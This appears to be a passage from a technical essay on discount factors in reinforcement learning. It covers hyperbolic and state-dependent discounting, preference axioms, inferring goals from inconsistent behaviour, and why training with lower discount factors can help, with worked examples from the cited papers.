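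A trainer who asks for "as fast as possible" could mean either route. If she sends the robot on this errand all day, she probably wants the lowest average time, which the sure route gives her. If she needs a tool within 5 steps, she should want the gamble, because the robot always arrives too late on the sure route. If the deadline is 15 steps, she should want the sure route, because it always gets the robot there in time, while the gamble fails half the time. A discounted reward suits a trainer who loses the same fraction of the remaining value with every step, for example because the robot is carrying ice and a tenth of what is left melts at each step.

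A penalty of −1 per step measures average time only if γ = 1. With a lower γ, the penalties for a trip of n steps add up to −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). This total is an increasing linear function of γⁿ, so the robot ranks the routes just as it would with a discounted reward at the goal. If a designer adds a step penalty but leaves γ at 0.9, the robot can still choose a route that is slower on average for the chance of a quick trip.

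A fixed penalty for each step of waiting also differs from discounting in that the agent's choice can change when all rewards grow by the same factor. Suppose an agent can have 5 after two steps or 6 after four. With γ = 0.9, these are worth 4.05 and 3.94, so the agent takes the 5, and it would still take the earlier reward if both were ten times larger. With a penalty of 1 per step instead, they are worth 3 and 2, so the agent again takes the earlier reward. But rewards of 50 and 60 would be worth 48 and 56, so it would wait for the later one. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, suggest that losses from waiting, such as lost energy or missed opportunities, could explain why experimenters find that subjects discount large rewards less than small ones.

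### The risk that the task ends

The usual economic reason for discounting is that a delayed reward may be lost before it arrives. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive at any time and eat them all. If the crows come with probability 1 − γ at each step, berries that ripen in t steps will still be there with probability γ^t, so the bird should multiply their value by γ^t. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* makes the same point about a lender, who should charge interest in line with the risk that the borrower defaults.

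In reinforcement learning, the risk of losing later rewards can be modelled as a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the episode ends. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that every policy's expected undiscounted return under this risk equals its expected discounted return without it. At γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of being stopped at each step and takes 100 steps on average, which is also its effective horizon.

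Under this interpretation, the trainer need not be impatient. She wants as much total reward as possible, and the discount factor accounts for the chance that the robot breaks down before collecting later rewards. The trainer should therefore estimate γ from the actual risk. If the robot breaks down about once in 10,000 steps, γ should be about 0.9999. A much lower value would make the robot neglect rewards that it would probably last long enough to collect. If the robot also breaks down at a realistic rate during training, discounting for that risk counts it twice. For example, a 99 per cent chance of surviving each step combined with γ = 0.99 gives an overall factor of about 0.98, which halves the horizon from about 100 steps to about 50.

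A single γ is also appropriate only if the risk is the same whatever the robot does. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can put itself in danger through its choice of policy. If a robot risks falling whenever it uses the stairs, a constant γ gives it no reason to avoid them. A constant γ also adds no penalty for losing the robot, because the end of an episode only stops further reward.

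Designers can avoid both problems by modeling the risk as part of the environment. A fall then becomes a possible transition to an end state, with its own probability and penalty. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) discuss a proposal to drop discounting entirely and express both risk and time preferences this way. They call it elegant and note that it allows far more complex preferences than a list of discount weights. Without discounting, however, the designer has to ensure that total rewards stay finite, and loses a direct way to adjust how far-sighted the agent is.

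### When nobody knows the risk

The designer may know that the task could end early but not how likely this is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this uncertainty changes the shape of the discount curve. Let λ be the hazard rate, the risk of ending per unit of time, so that the chance of surviving for t steps is e^(−λt) and γ = e^(−λ). Suppose that the designer's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low risks more likely than high ones. Averaging the survival chance over these beliefs gives

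∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

Weighting a reward by 1/(1 + kt) is called hyperbolic discounting. With k = 0.05, a reward 100 steps away keeps 17 per cent of its value, compared with 0.7 per cent under a known risk of 0.05. This is because an agent that survives for 100 steps is probably in a low-risk environment, so those environments contribute most to the average at long delays. Other beliefs about the risk give different weights. For example, if every risk between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

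Fedus and colleagues built agents that discount hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discount curve is a weighted average of exponential curves with different discount factors γ, so their agent learns a separate value estimate for each of several discount factors and combines the estimates. They tested it in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses once between paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so larger rewards take disproportionately longer to reach. The agent trains without risk, but in each test episode it faces an unknown hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05.

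When the hyperbolic agent's k matched the true value, the mean squared error of its path values was 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single γ. But an agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the best path, so its errors would have mattered only if it had faced other choices. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on knowing roughly how the risks were distributed. With k at half its true value, its error was 0.814, worse than that of the best single γ. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

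Fedus and colleagues then tried the method on 19 Atari games, and it beat a strong standard agent on 14 of them. An agent that learned values for many discount factors but acted on only one did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several horizons at once, and is not evidence that an agent should act on hyperbolic values.

### When plans change as rewards come closer

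Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its choices. Suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), and it chooses between a reward of 5 and a reward of 8 that comes one step later. If the 5 is available now, the 8 is worth 8/2 = 4, so the agent takes the 5. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and 8/12 ≈ 0.67, so the agent plans to wait for the 8. But if it applies the same curve ten steps later, it takes the 5. An agent that discounts exponentially compares 5 with 8γ at every distance, so its preference doesn't change as the rewards get closer.

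People sometimes choose a smaller reward because it comes sooner. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

An unknown risk does not explain these reversals. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that someone who is unsure of the risk should lower her estimate as time passes and nothing goes wrong, and so become more patient. In the example, surviving ten steps changes the curve from 1/(1 + t) to 11/(11 + t). The reward of 8 is then worth 7.33, so the agent keeps to its plan. An agent that restarts the curve 1/(1 + t) at every step ignores the evidence from its own survival. This problem could not appear in Pathworld, because the agent there makes only one decision.

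Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting". Sozou's argument explains why a person would be more patient when choosing between distant rewards than in a separate choice between near ones, but not why she would reverse a particular choice as the rewards come closer.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay the same exactly when it always weights future dates in the same proportions as it did at the start. The agent that updates its estimate of the risk meets this condition because its new weight for each date is 11 times the original one. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the ratio between the weights of successive steps has to be constant, and only γ^t has this property. Robert Strotz published this last result in 1955–56. To be consistent, an agent that restarts its curve at each step must therefore use an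 exponential one, but an agent whose weights belong to fixed dates can use other curves.

In the worst case, an inconsistent agent never collects any reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and none to anything later. It can collect only one reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on for as long as it waits. At every step the agent prefers to wait one more, so it waits forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon, although Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in games. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ, do little harm.

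### What rational preferences require

Economists have also tried to derive discounting from general principles of rational preference. Tjalling Koopmans gave the first such derivation in 1960. One of his axioms, stationarity, is that if two streams of outcomes start with the same outcome, removing it and moving the rest one step earlier doesn't change which stream is better. Together with the assumption that a stream's value is a weighted sum of its outcomes, this leads to a constant discount factor.

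Stationarity is a stronger requirement than consistency over time. Suppose a trainer needs a robot through Friday and doesn't care what it does afterwards. She would give up 1 unit of work on Thursday for 2 units on Friday, but she would not give up 1 unit on Friday for 2 units on Saturday. Her preferences violate stationarity, but her plans never change, because she always gives the same weight to each date.

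Koopmans's axioms concern fixed streams of outcomes, but an agent makes choices and faces random events along the way. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) therefore sets out seven axioms for preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a start state together with a policy. A trainer could have reasons to object to each axiom.

1. **Asymmetry.** Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. A diner who likes pizza more than pasta but hates eating the same meal twice in a row may seem to break this rule, since her preference changes from one evening to the next. Pitis's answer is to include the relevant history in the state.
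2. **Negative transitivity.** If A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. A trainer may see no difference between trips of 10 and 11 seconds, or between 11 and 12, and still prefer 10 to 12.
3. **Independence.** If A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that the alternative is the same in both gambles. But if a robot has one meal for two equally hungry patients, its trainer may prefer a coin toss to giving the meal to either of them outright. The axioms allow this only if the fairness of the toss counts as part of the outcome.
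4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse. A trainer might reply that no chance of injury, however small, is worth a faster delivery. Few people follow this rule in their own lives, since they drive to save time.
5. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a given start state are equally good there. A trainer may still care that one of them would have hit a child if a child had stepped out. To express this, she has to compare the policies from other start states.
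6. **Dynamic consistency.** Taking an action does not change how someone ranks the ways of continuing after it. People who reverse their choices violate this axiom, so it fails as a description of them. It is more convincing as a requirement for a robot, because a trainer rarely wants one that drops its plan without learning anything new.
7. **Horizon continuity.** If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the result approaches the value of the first policy as n grows. A trainer who wants a reservoir never to run dry could disagree, because a policy that empties it after a million years still fails. Average reward, which ignores anything temporary, also violates this axiom.

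Even someone who accepts all seven axioms need not have a constant discount factor. The first four are those of standard expected utility theory, under which two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. By dynamic consistency, the utilities before an action and after it must rank the ways of continuing alike. So

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected value of U(next state, Π),

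where Π is the policy that the agent follows after action a. The added constant R is the reward, and the multiplier Γ is the discount factor. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ the same for every state and action.

### Preferences that a fixed factor cannot express

Pitis gives an example of preferences that satisfy the axioms but do not fit any fixed γ. Someone walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. She can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. She assigns these utilities:

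| Behaviour | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, take one step, then jump down | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, take one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

With a fixed γ, the Bellman equation determines the reward for each step from these values. The reward must be 70 − 80γ for one step along the middle path and 60 − 70γ for one step along the high path. The middle path's reward is therefore 10(1 − γ) higher at every step, so for any γ below 1, staying on it forever is worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path. This contradicts the walker's values, which put the high path 50 above the middle one.

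Discount factors that depend on the state and action do remove it. In Pitis's solution, a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and every other action has a factor of 0.9. Staying on the high path is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one step before jumping twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

The example assumes that the walker's state consists only of the path she is on. A designer could keep γ fixed by also recording the product of all past discount factors in the state and scaling each reward to match. But the reward for a step along the high path would then depend on how the walker got there. Pitis assigns the utilities by hand, arguing only that they don't look irrational, so the example does not show that real trainers have such preferences.

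State-dependent factors also have more ordinary uses. A factor of 0 can mark the end of a task, and a robot could have a factor of 0.999 on a dry floor and 0.95 on ice to reflect its chance of staying upright. Pitis also allows factors above 1, as long as the weight on distant rewards still shrinks overall. Suppose staying on the high path has a factor of 1.2, but the walker slips to the middle path half the time and then jumps down. If x is the value of trying to stay, then x = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5x + 0.5 × 80), which gives x = 182.5. A factor above 1 cannot be a chance of survival, so a designer who used one would have to explain why later outcomes matter more after some actions than after others.

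A designer can also keep γ fixed and choose the rewards to compensate. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards gives the true utility of following the best policy from every state, and of taking any action first and then following the best policy. The designer needs the best policy's utilities to calculate these rewards, so the method helps little when the purpose of learning is to find that policy.

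The rewards can also put suboptimal policies in the wrong order, which matters if the agent never finds the best policy. With γ = 0.9 in the cliff example, staying on the high path is worth −30, while moving down to the middle path and staying there is worth −20. So an agent on the high path that had not discovered the low path would move down to the middle one. With Pitis's discount factors, this move lowers the walker's true utility from 50 to −2.

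### Which choice expresses the goal

Trainers' choices, like other people's, change as rewards come closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later has a reward of 30. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

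Skalse and Abate describe three ways such a person might act. If she is resolute, she keeps to her first plan and exercises. If she is naive, she buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go home and doesn't buy it. Under exponential discounting, all three would do the same thing.

The designer of a robot that helps this person has to decide whether it should get her to the gym. One argument for her earlier choice is that people often try to bind themselves to such choices. Strotz observed that people who save for Christmas tend to spend the money on summer holidays, and that some prevent this by using accounts they can't draw on. Someone who opens such an account treats her later urge to spend as a mistake. According to *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, researchers have widely proposed hyperbolic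 discounting to explain impulsive behaviour that undermines long-term plans. If they are right, a robot that copied a person's discount curve would also copy behaviour she regrets.

Her later choice may still be the better one. Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose their blackbird can watch either the raspberries or some blackberries, which are worth more but will probably ripen later. It first chooses the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. Each day that they don't, this chance shrinks, and the bird loses more than it would if the same happened with raspberries, because blackberries are worth more. Eventually it does better to switch. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that evolution may have given animals and people urges that suit such situations, and that these urges mislead them only when the timing of rewards is unusual.

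A person may also take the smaller reward because she doubts that the larger one will ever come. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that in Sozou's account, k measures how risky a person thinks a delay is, and dislike of waiting plays no part. If this is why she takes 5 now, and the robot can guarantee her 8 one step later, the robot serves her goal by waiting.

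So neither the earlier nor the later choice is always the right guide. The earlier choice is better evidence of the person's goal if she learned nothing new between the two, only the date changed, and she would have wanted someone to hold her to the first.

### Inferring goals from inconsistent behaviour

Often a designer can't ask these questions and has only a record of what someone did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's rewards from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she acts nearly optimally apart from random errors. This assumption can lead to the wrong conclusion about someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue that the learner needs to model systematic mistakes as well as random ones.

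One model uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, tendency to make random errors and awareness of her own impatience best explain a person's behaviour. In one example, a woman walking towards a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop and goes into it instead. If she did not foresee her impatience, her route suggests that she values the cafe more, but not by enough to resist the donuts. A woman who foresees the temptation takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

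In another test, the model's input was a person choosing the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe. A model that did not allow for impatience inferred that she preferred donuts and treated her visit to the cafe as a random error. The 0.59 depended on the model's initial assumptions, and it rose as Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of large random errors.

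They also asked 120 people to explain the walks past and around the donut shop. Both groups rated explanations based on temptation highest, although they had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice. This suggests that people find the model's reasoning about such cases natural. It can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the walkers were imaginary.

A person's behaviour can misrepresent her goals because she is impatient, but also because she is still learning how to achieve them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who infers the preferences of such a learner by watching her improve. They establish guarantees for some inference methods and prove that others cannot have them.

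A learner may be unable to work out what to do for someone even with unlimited data and a perfect model of her discounting. Skalse and Abate prove this for tasks that always end and people who choose better actions more often, but not always. For example, a person who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) might choose between A, which gives her 5 now, and B, which is followed by another step at which she has no choice to make. B could give her either nothing now and 8 at the next step, or 4 now and nothing later. B is worth 4 to her in both cases, so she behaves the same way. But a robot that serves her with γ = 0.9 should choose B in the first case, where B is worth 7.2, and A in the second.

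The problem arises in nearly every environment of this kind whenever the person and the robot put different weights on the next step relative to the current one, so it also arises when the person discounts exponentially but the robot uses a different γ. Evans and colleagues get an answer by assuming in advance which utilities are possible. More varied observations can also help. If B's second step comes one step later, B is worth 8/3 to the person in the first case and still 4 in the second, so the robot can now tell from her choices which rewards she has.

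## Training with a lower discount factor than the task calls for

Even when a designer knows which γ matches the trainer's goal, an agent may behave better if it learns with a lower one. The evaluation discount is the γ the trainer uses to judge the finished behaviour, and the training discount is the γ the agent uses while it learns or plans.

The discount factor used in training often differs from the one used in evaluation. Researchers who train simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, usually report the total reward over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, which is equivalent to an evaluation discount factor of 1. But they commonly train with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a reward 500 steps away a weight of 0.007.

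One reason to train with a lower discount factor is that it reduces noise in the return. Suppose every reward contains an independent random error with a variance of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted return has an error variance of 1,000, while at γ = 0.99 the variance is only about 50. The typical error falls from about 32 to about 7, so the agent can more easily detect an action that makes a difference of a few points over the next few dozen steps. However, the lower discount factor also introduces bias, because the agent learns to neglect rewards that come late.

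Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, to train MuJoCo robots at five discount factors from 0.95 to 1, and scored all of them without discounting. The best factor was always below 1, and training at 1 usually hurt performance.

Noise explains only part of this result. Zhang and colleagues also gave the network that estimates values several samples of what could follow each state, which should have made its training targets less noisy. The extra samples significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks at γ = 1, but did no comparable harm at γ = 0.99. They conclude that a network trained without discounting makes worse predictions for states it has not trained on, probably because it has more difficulty learning useful internal features.

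### Short horizons when data are scarce

Engineers have long shortened the planning horizon to save computing time. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that a shorter horizon can also improve an agent's behaviour when it has learned its model of the environment from limited data. They credit Petrik and Scherrer (2009) with a similar earlier result for errors caused by simplified calculations.

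The agent counts how often each action led to each state in its data, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and plans the best policy for that model. The planning loss is the largest difference in value, across all states, between the truly best policy and this one. Both values are calculated in the real environment with the evaluation discount.

A planner with a higher discount factor γ is more likely to overfit, choosing a policy that looks good only because of accidents in the data. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be best at γ = 0, whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, the number of policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities never falls. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided that the best available reward is smaller in some states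 than in others. When more policies could be best, errors in the estimated transition probabilities are more likely to make a poor one look best.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is at most

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) · R + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·P/δ) / 2n ),

where γₑ is the evaluation discount, γ is the training discount, R is the largest possible reward (none may be negative), S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state.

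The first term is the error from training with a shorter horizon. It equals (Hₑ − H) · R, where H = 1/(1−γ) is the training horizon, Hₑ is the evaluation horizon and R is the maximum reward, so each step the designer cuts from the horizon adds at most R to the error. The second term is the error from overfitting, which grows at least as fast as H² and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, an evaluation discount of 0.99 and δ = 0.05, counting all 1,024 policies, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 10 steps if the agent has 10,000 samples of each action in each state. With a million samples of each, it is lowest at about 96 steps, close to the evaluation horizon of 100. But with 10,000 samples, even the lowest value of the bound is 95, when the largest possible loss is 100 (taking R = 1). The bound explains why the best γ rises with the amount of data,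 but a designer can't use it to calculate that γ.

The experiments used far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and collected 5 to 50 runs of ten random steps in each, so the agent averaged at most about 25 samples per state-action pair. In the environment they show as typical, the loss was lowest at an intermediate γ. Across all environments, the average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the evaluation discount of 0.99. The best γ also tended to rise with the amount of data within almost every environment.

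The same pattern appeared in a planner that was given the rules of its environment but could simulate only a sample of possible futures. In a benchmark problem about a rover collecting rocks, the planner always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. The designer divides the data into parts, plans with a model built from all but one part, and evaluates the policy at the evaluation discount in a model built from the part left out. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data, while none of the three fixed values they compared (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) did so throughout. But a model built from a small held-out part has errors too, and it can make the environment look more predictable than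 it is, which may make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

When the model is accurate, there is no overfitting to prevent, so the only benefit of a short horizon is less computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines how much worse the agent then behaves, and finds properties of the rewards, the transitions and the two together that limit the loss.

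### A low discount factor as a penalty on large values

Many agents learn values directly, without a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a low γ acts as a form of regularisation for these agents. Regularisation is any change to a learning method that discourages it from fitting chance patterns in the data, often by penalising large parameters.

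The standard update moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. The size of the move is proportional to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s), which one can rewrite as

(γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)·V(s) ].

The first three terms in the brackets are the error at the full evaluation discount γₑ, with rewards scaled up by γₑ/γ. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, exactly as a penalty of λV(s)² would, with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore has the same effect as keeping it at 0.99, increasing rewards by 10%, taking slightly smaller learning steps, and adding a penalty with λ = 0.05. Lowering γ to 0.5 instead gives λ = 0.49.

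The penalty from a low γ applies each time the agent updates a state, so it has little effect on states that rarely appear in the data. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low γ to help less when the data cover the states unevenly, and their tests in small random grids confirmed this. A low γ also helped less when the agent moved quickly through the whole environment, because a short sample then represents the environment fairly well. In these grids, an ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well as a low γ.

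Amit and colleagues also trained simulated MuJoCo robots on 200,000 steps of experience or fewer and scored them without discounting. With 200,000 steps, discount factors around 0.99 were best. With less experience, lower discount factors generally did better, but the results differed so much between tasks that they recommend searching for the best value for each environment and amount of data.

### Why very low discount factors fail

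Even if a low γ acts as a helpful penalty, engineers don't often use values such as 0.5, because with neural networks and other approximations such values usually perform badly in tasks where rewards are rare. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli investigated whether the objective or the learning method is at fault.

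"Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning" isolates the effect of the objective by comparing exactly optimal policies for different values of γ. In its small tasks, the agent had 12 steps to collect as much reward as possible. The paper calls the reward lost by optimising a discounted sum the metric gap. In one task the agent had to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward, and high discount factors gave a smaller gap. In another, the agent could collect a small object nearby and a large one further off. With a high γ it went for the large object first and ran out of time, while with a low γ it took the nearer object first and collected everything. In a third task, wind could blow the agent into a penalty, and an intermediate γ was best. A low γ can therefore suit an undiscounted goal even when the agent learns perfectly.

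One experiment separated γ's effect on learning from its effect on the optimal policy by using a chain of 50 states in which always moving left was optimal at every γ. An agent with a separate entry for each state learned this policy at all discount factors. When neighbouring states shared parameters, final performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold, and the threshold was higher when there was more sharing.

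Van Seijen and colleagues propose that a low γ causes trouble because the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, differs between states. The usual explanation is that a low γ makes the gaps too small to learn. They tested this by multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger, and performance hardly changed. Adding 100 to all values, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values, also had little effect.

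A corridor without random events shows how large these differences can be. If the robot is n moves from a reward of 1, a wrong move adds two moves to its path, so the action gap is γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ⁺¹. At γ = 0.8, the gap is 0.36 next to the goal and about 0.00005 when the goal is 41 moves away, a ratio of about 7,500. At γ = 0.99, the ratio is only 1.5. At γ = 0.8, a network whose errors are about the same size everywhere can be accurate enough to choose well near the goal and still choose almost at random far from it.

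One remedy is to learn the logarithm of each value. If one action reaches a reward two steps later than another, the logarithms of their values differ by −2 ln γ at every distance from the reward, or about 0.45 at γ = 0.8. The method adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, and this limits how far from a reward the gaps stay even. When outcomes are random, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so the method does part of its averaging on the ordinary scale. It also learns positive and negative rewards separately, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

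In the chain, the new method learned the best policy at low discount factors too. Van Seijen and colleagues then modified DQN, a standard agent for Atari games. On the six games they used for tuning, the original agent did best at γ = 0.99 and the modified one at 0.96. The modified agent also performed strongly across 55 games. Lowering γ to values such as 0.5 still brought no improvement. They doubt that a better match with the score fully explains the success at 0.96.

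A training discount factor slightly below 1 can also be too low. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm as it ran. Run lengths varied greatly, and a conventional discount factor consistently reduced performance. Training with γ = 1 fixed this for a DQN variant, but PPO then had high variance. The best training discount factor therefore depends on the learning method as well as the task.

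### The discount term that most programs leave out

In policy-gradient methods, the correct update for the discounted return uses γ in two places. It discounts the rewards that follow an action, which gives Q(s, a), and it multiplies the contribution of the action at step t by γᵗ, because that action can only affect rewards at least t steps from the start.

Most programs omit this second factor. At γ = 0.99 it is below 0.007 from step 500 onwards, so a program that included it would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step episode. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) says the factor is omitted to improve stability and reduce variance. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) states that it omits the factor and notes that in certain cases the resulting update maximises average performance.

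In general, though, the shortened update follows neither the discounted nor the undiscounted return. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* proves that for every γ below 1 there are tasks in which the update does not follow the slope of any function. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and gets a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly both times. Let p and q be its probabilities of choosing correctly at the first and second decision. The discounted return is γpq, so its slope is γq in the direction of p and γp in the direction of q. The shortened update drops the factor γᵗ, which changes the second slope to p. If some function had the slopes γq and p, the derivative of γq with respect to q would have to equal the derivative of p with respect to p. These derivatives are γ and 1, so no such function exists unless γ = 1.

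The shortened update still works in this example because both slopes are positive and push the agent towards the right choices. It becomes risky when the agent must act the same way in different states, as in the earlier case where it learns the worst possible policy. The omitted factor determines how much each state counts when the states favor different changes to the policy. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also attributes the problem to ignoring the policy's effect on which states the agent visits.

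*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* examined eight papers that introduced popular algorithms and found that only one acknowledged the omission, while two wrongly claimed that their algorithms follow a gradient.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that the incorrect update often performs better, even when the goal is the discounted return, because it helps the network learn better internal features. They tested a version in which the extra weight on late decisions could affect only those features, and the results supported their view. But when they reversed the sign of the rewards after a certain step, so that late experience differed from early experience, the correct update did better. A trainer who judges the whole episode without discounting may have a better reason to accept the extra weight, because she cares about late decisions as much as early ones.

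### Changing γ during training

An agent's estimates are worst at the start of training, when it has little data. Designers can therefore begin with a low γ and raise it as the agent learns. Amit and colleagues trace such schedules to Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997) and report that OpenAI used a similar one for OpenAI Five, its agents for the video game Dota 2. If training continues long enough at the final γ, that value sets the objective, and the earlier values affect only how the agent learns to pursue it. An agent whose training stops soon after the last increase may still behave in ways that suited a shorter horizon.

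Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) let the agent tune γ itself, a method called meta-gradient learning, and Amit and colleagues describe the gains as significant. The agent updates its policy with the current γ, measures how well the new policy does on further experience, and then moves γ in the direction that would have made the update more successful. The agent must use a separate, fixed discount factor for this measurement. Otherwise, in a task with only positive rewards, it could raise its score just by raising γ, without behaving any better.

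Other methods keep the high γ but build up to it through lower ones. The agent first learns values for a short horizon, then learns what each longer horizon adds. This keeps some of the ease of training with a low γ without making the final agent short-sighted.

### Discounting across a language model's turns

Ayoub and colleagues discounted each token to shorten a model's reasoning. When a language model works in several turns, with feedback after each, the designer can discount each turn instead of each token. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. In each turn the model wrote a kernel, a program checked whether the kernel was correct and how fast it ran, and the model saw the results before its next attempt.

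Baronio and colleagues trained an agent to write kernels over several turns. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. Each turn's reward was the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones, with γ = 0.4 in the final training run. Rewarding each turn only for its own kernel would have discouraged failed attempts that lead to a fast kernel later. Giving all turns the best score any of them achieved would have ignored what each one contributed.

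A discount factor of 0.4 per turn is very low, with an effective horizon of fewer than two turns. But a turn may contain many thousands of tokens, and for a turn of 10,000 tokens, this factor is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token.

The team compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8, and also compared the sum with the maximum of the discounted scores. Suppose a cautious model writes three correct kernels at half the standard speed, which score 0.8 each. A bold one fails twice and then writes a kernel at twice the standard speed, which scores 2.3. The rewards for the first turn would be:

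| Reward rule | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.47 |

Baronio and colleagues judged the trained models by the fastest correct kernel in each run, and the bold model does better on that measure. In this example, only the maximum with γ = 0.8 also ranks the bold model higher. Even with an undiscounted sum, the cautious model would score slightly higher, 2.4 to 2.3. Yet in the experiment, training with the sum and γ = 0.4 produced the model that improved most over eight turns and performed best overall, although its first attempts were weaker.

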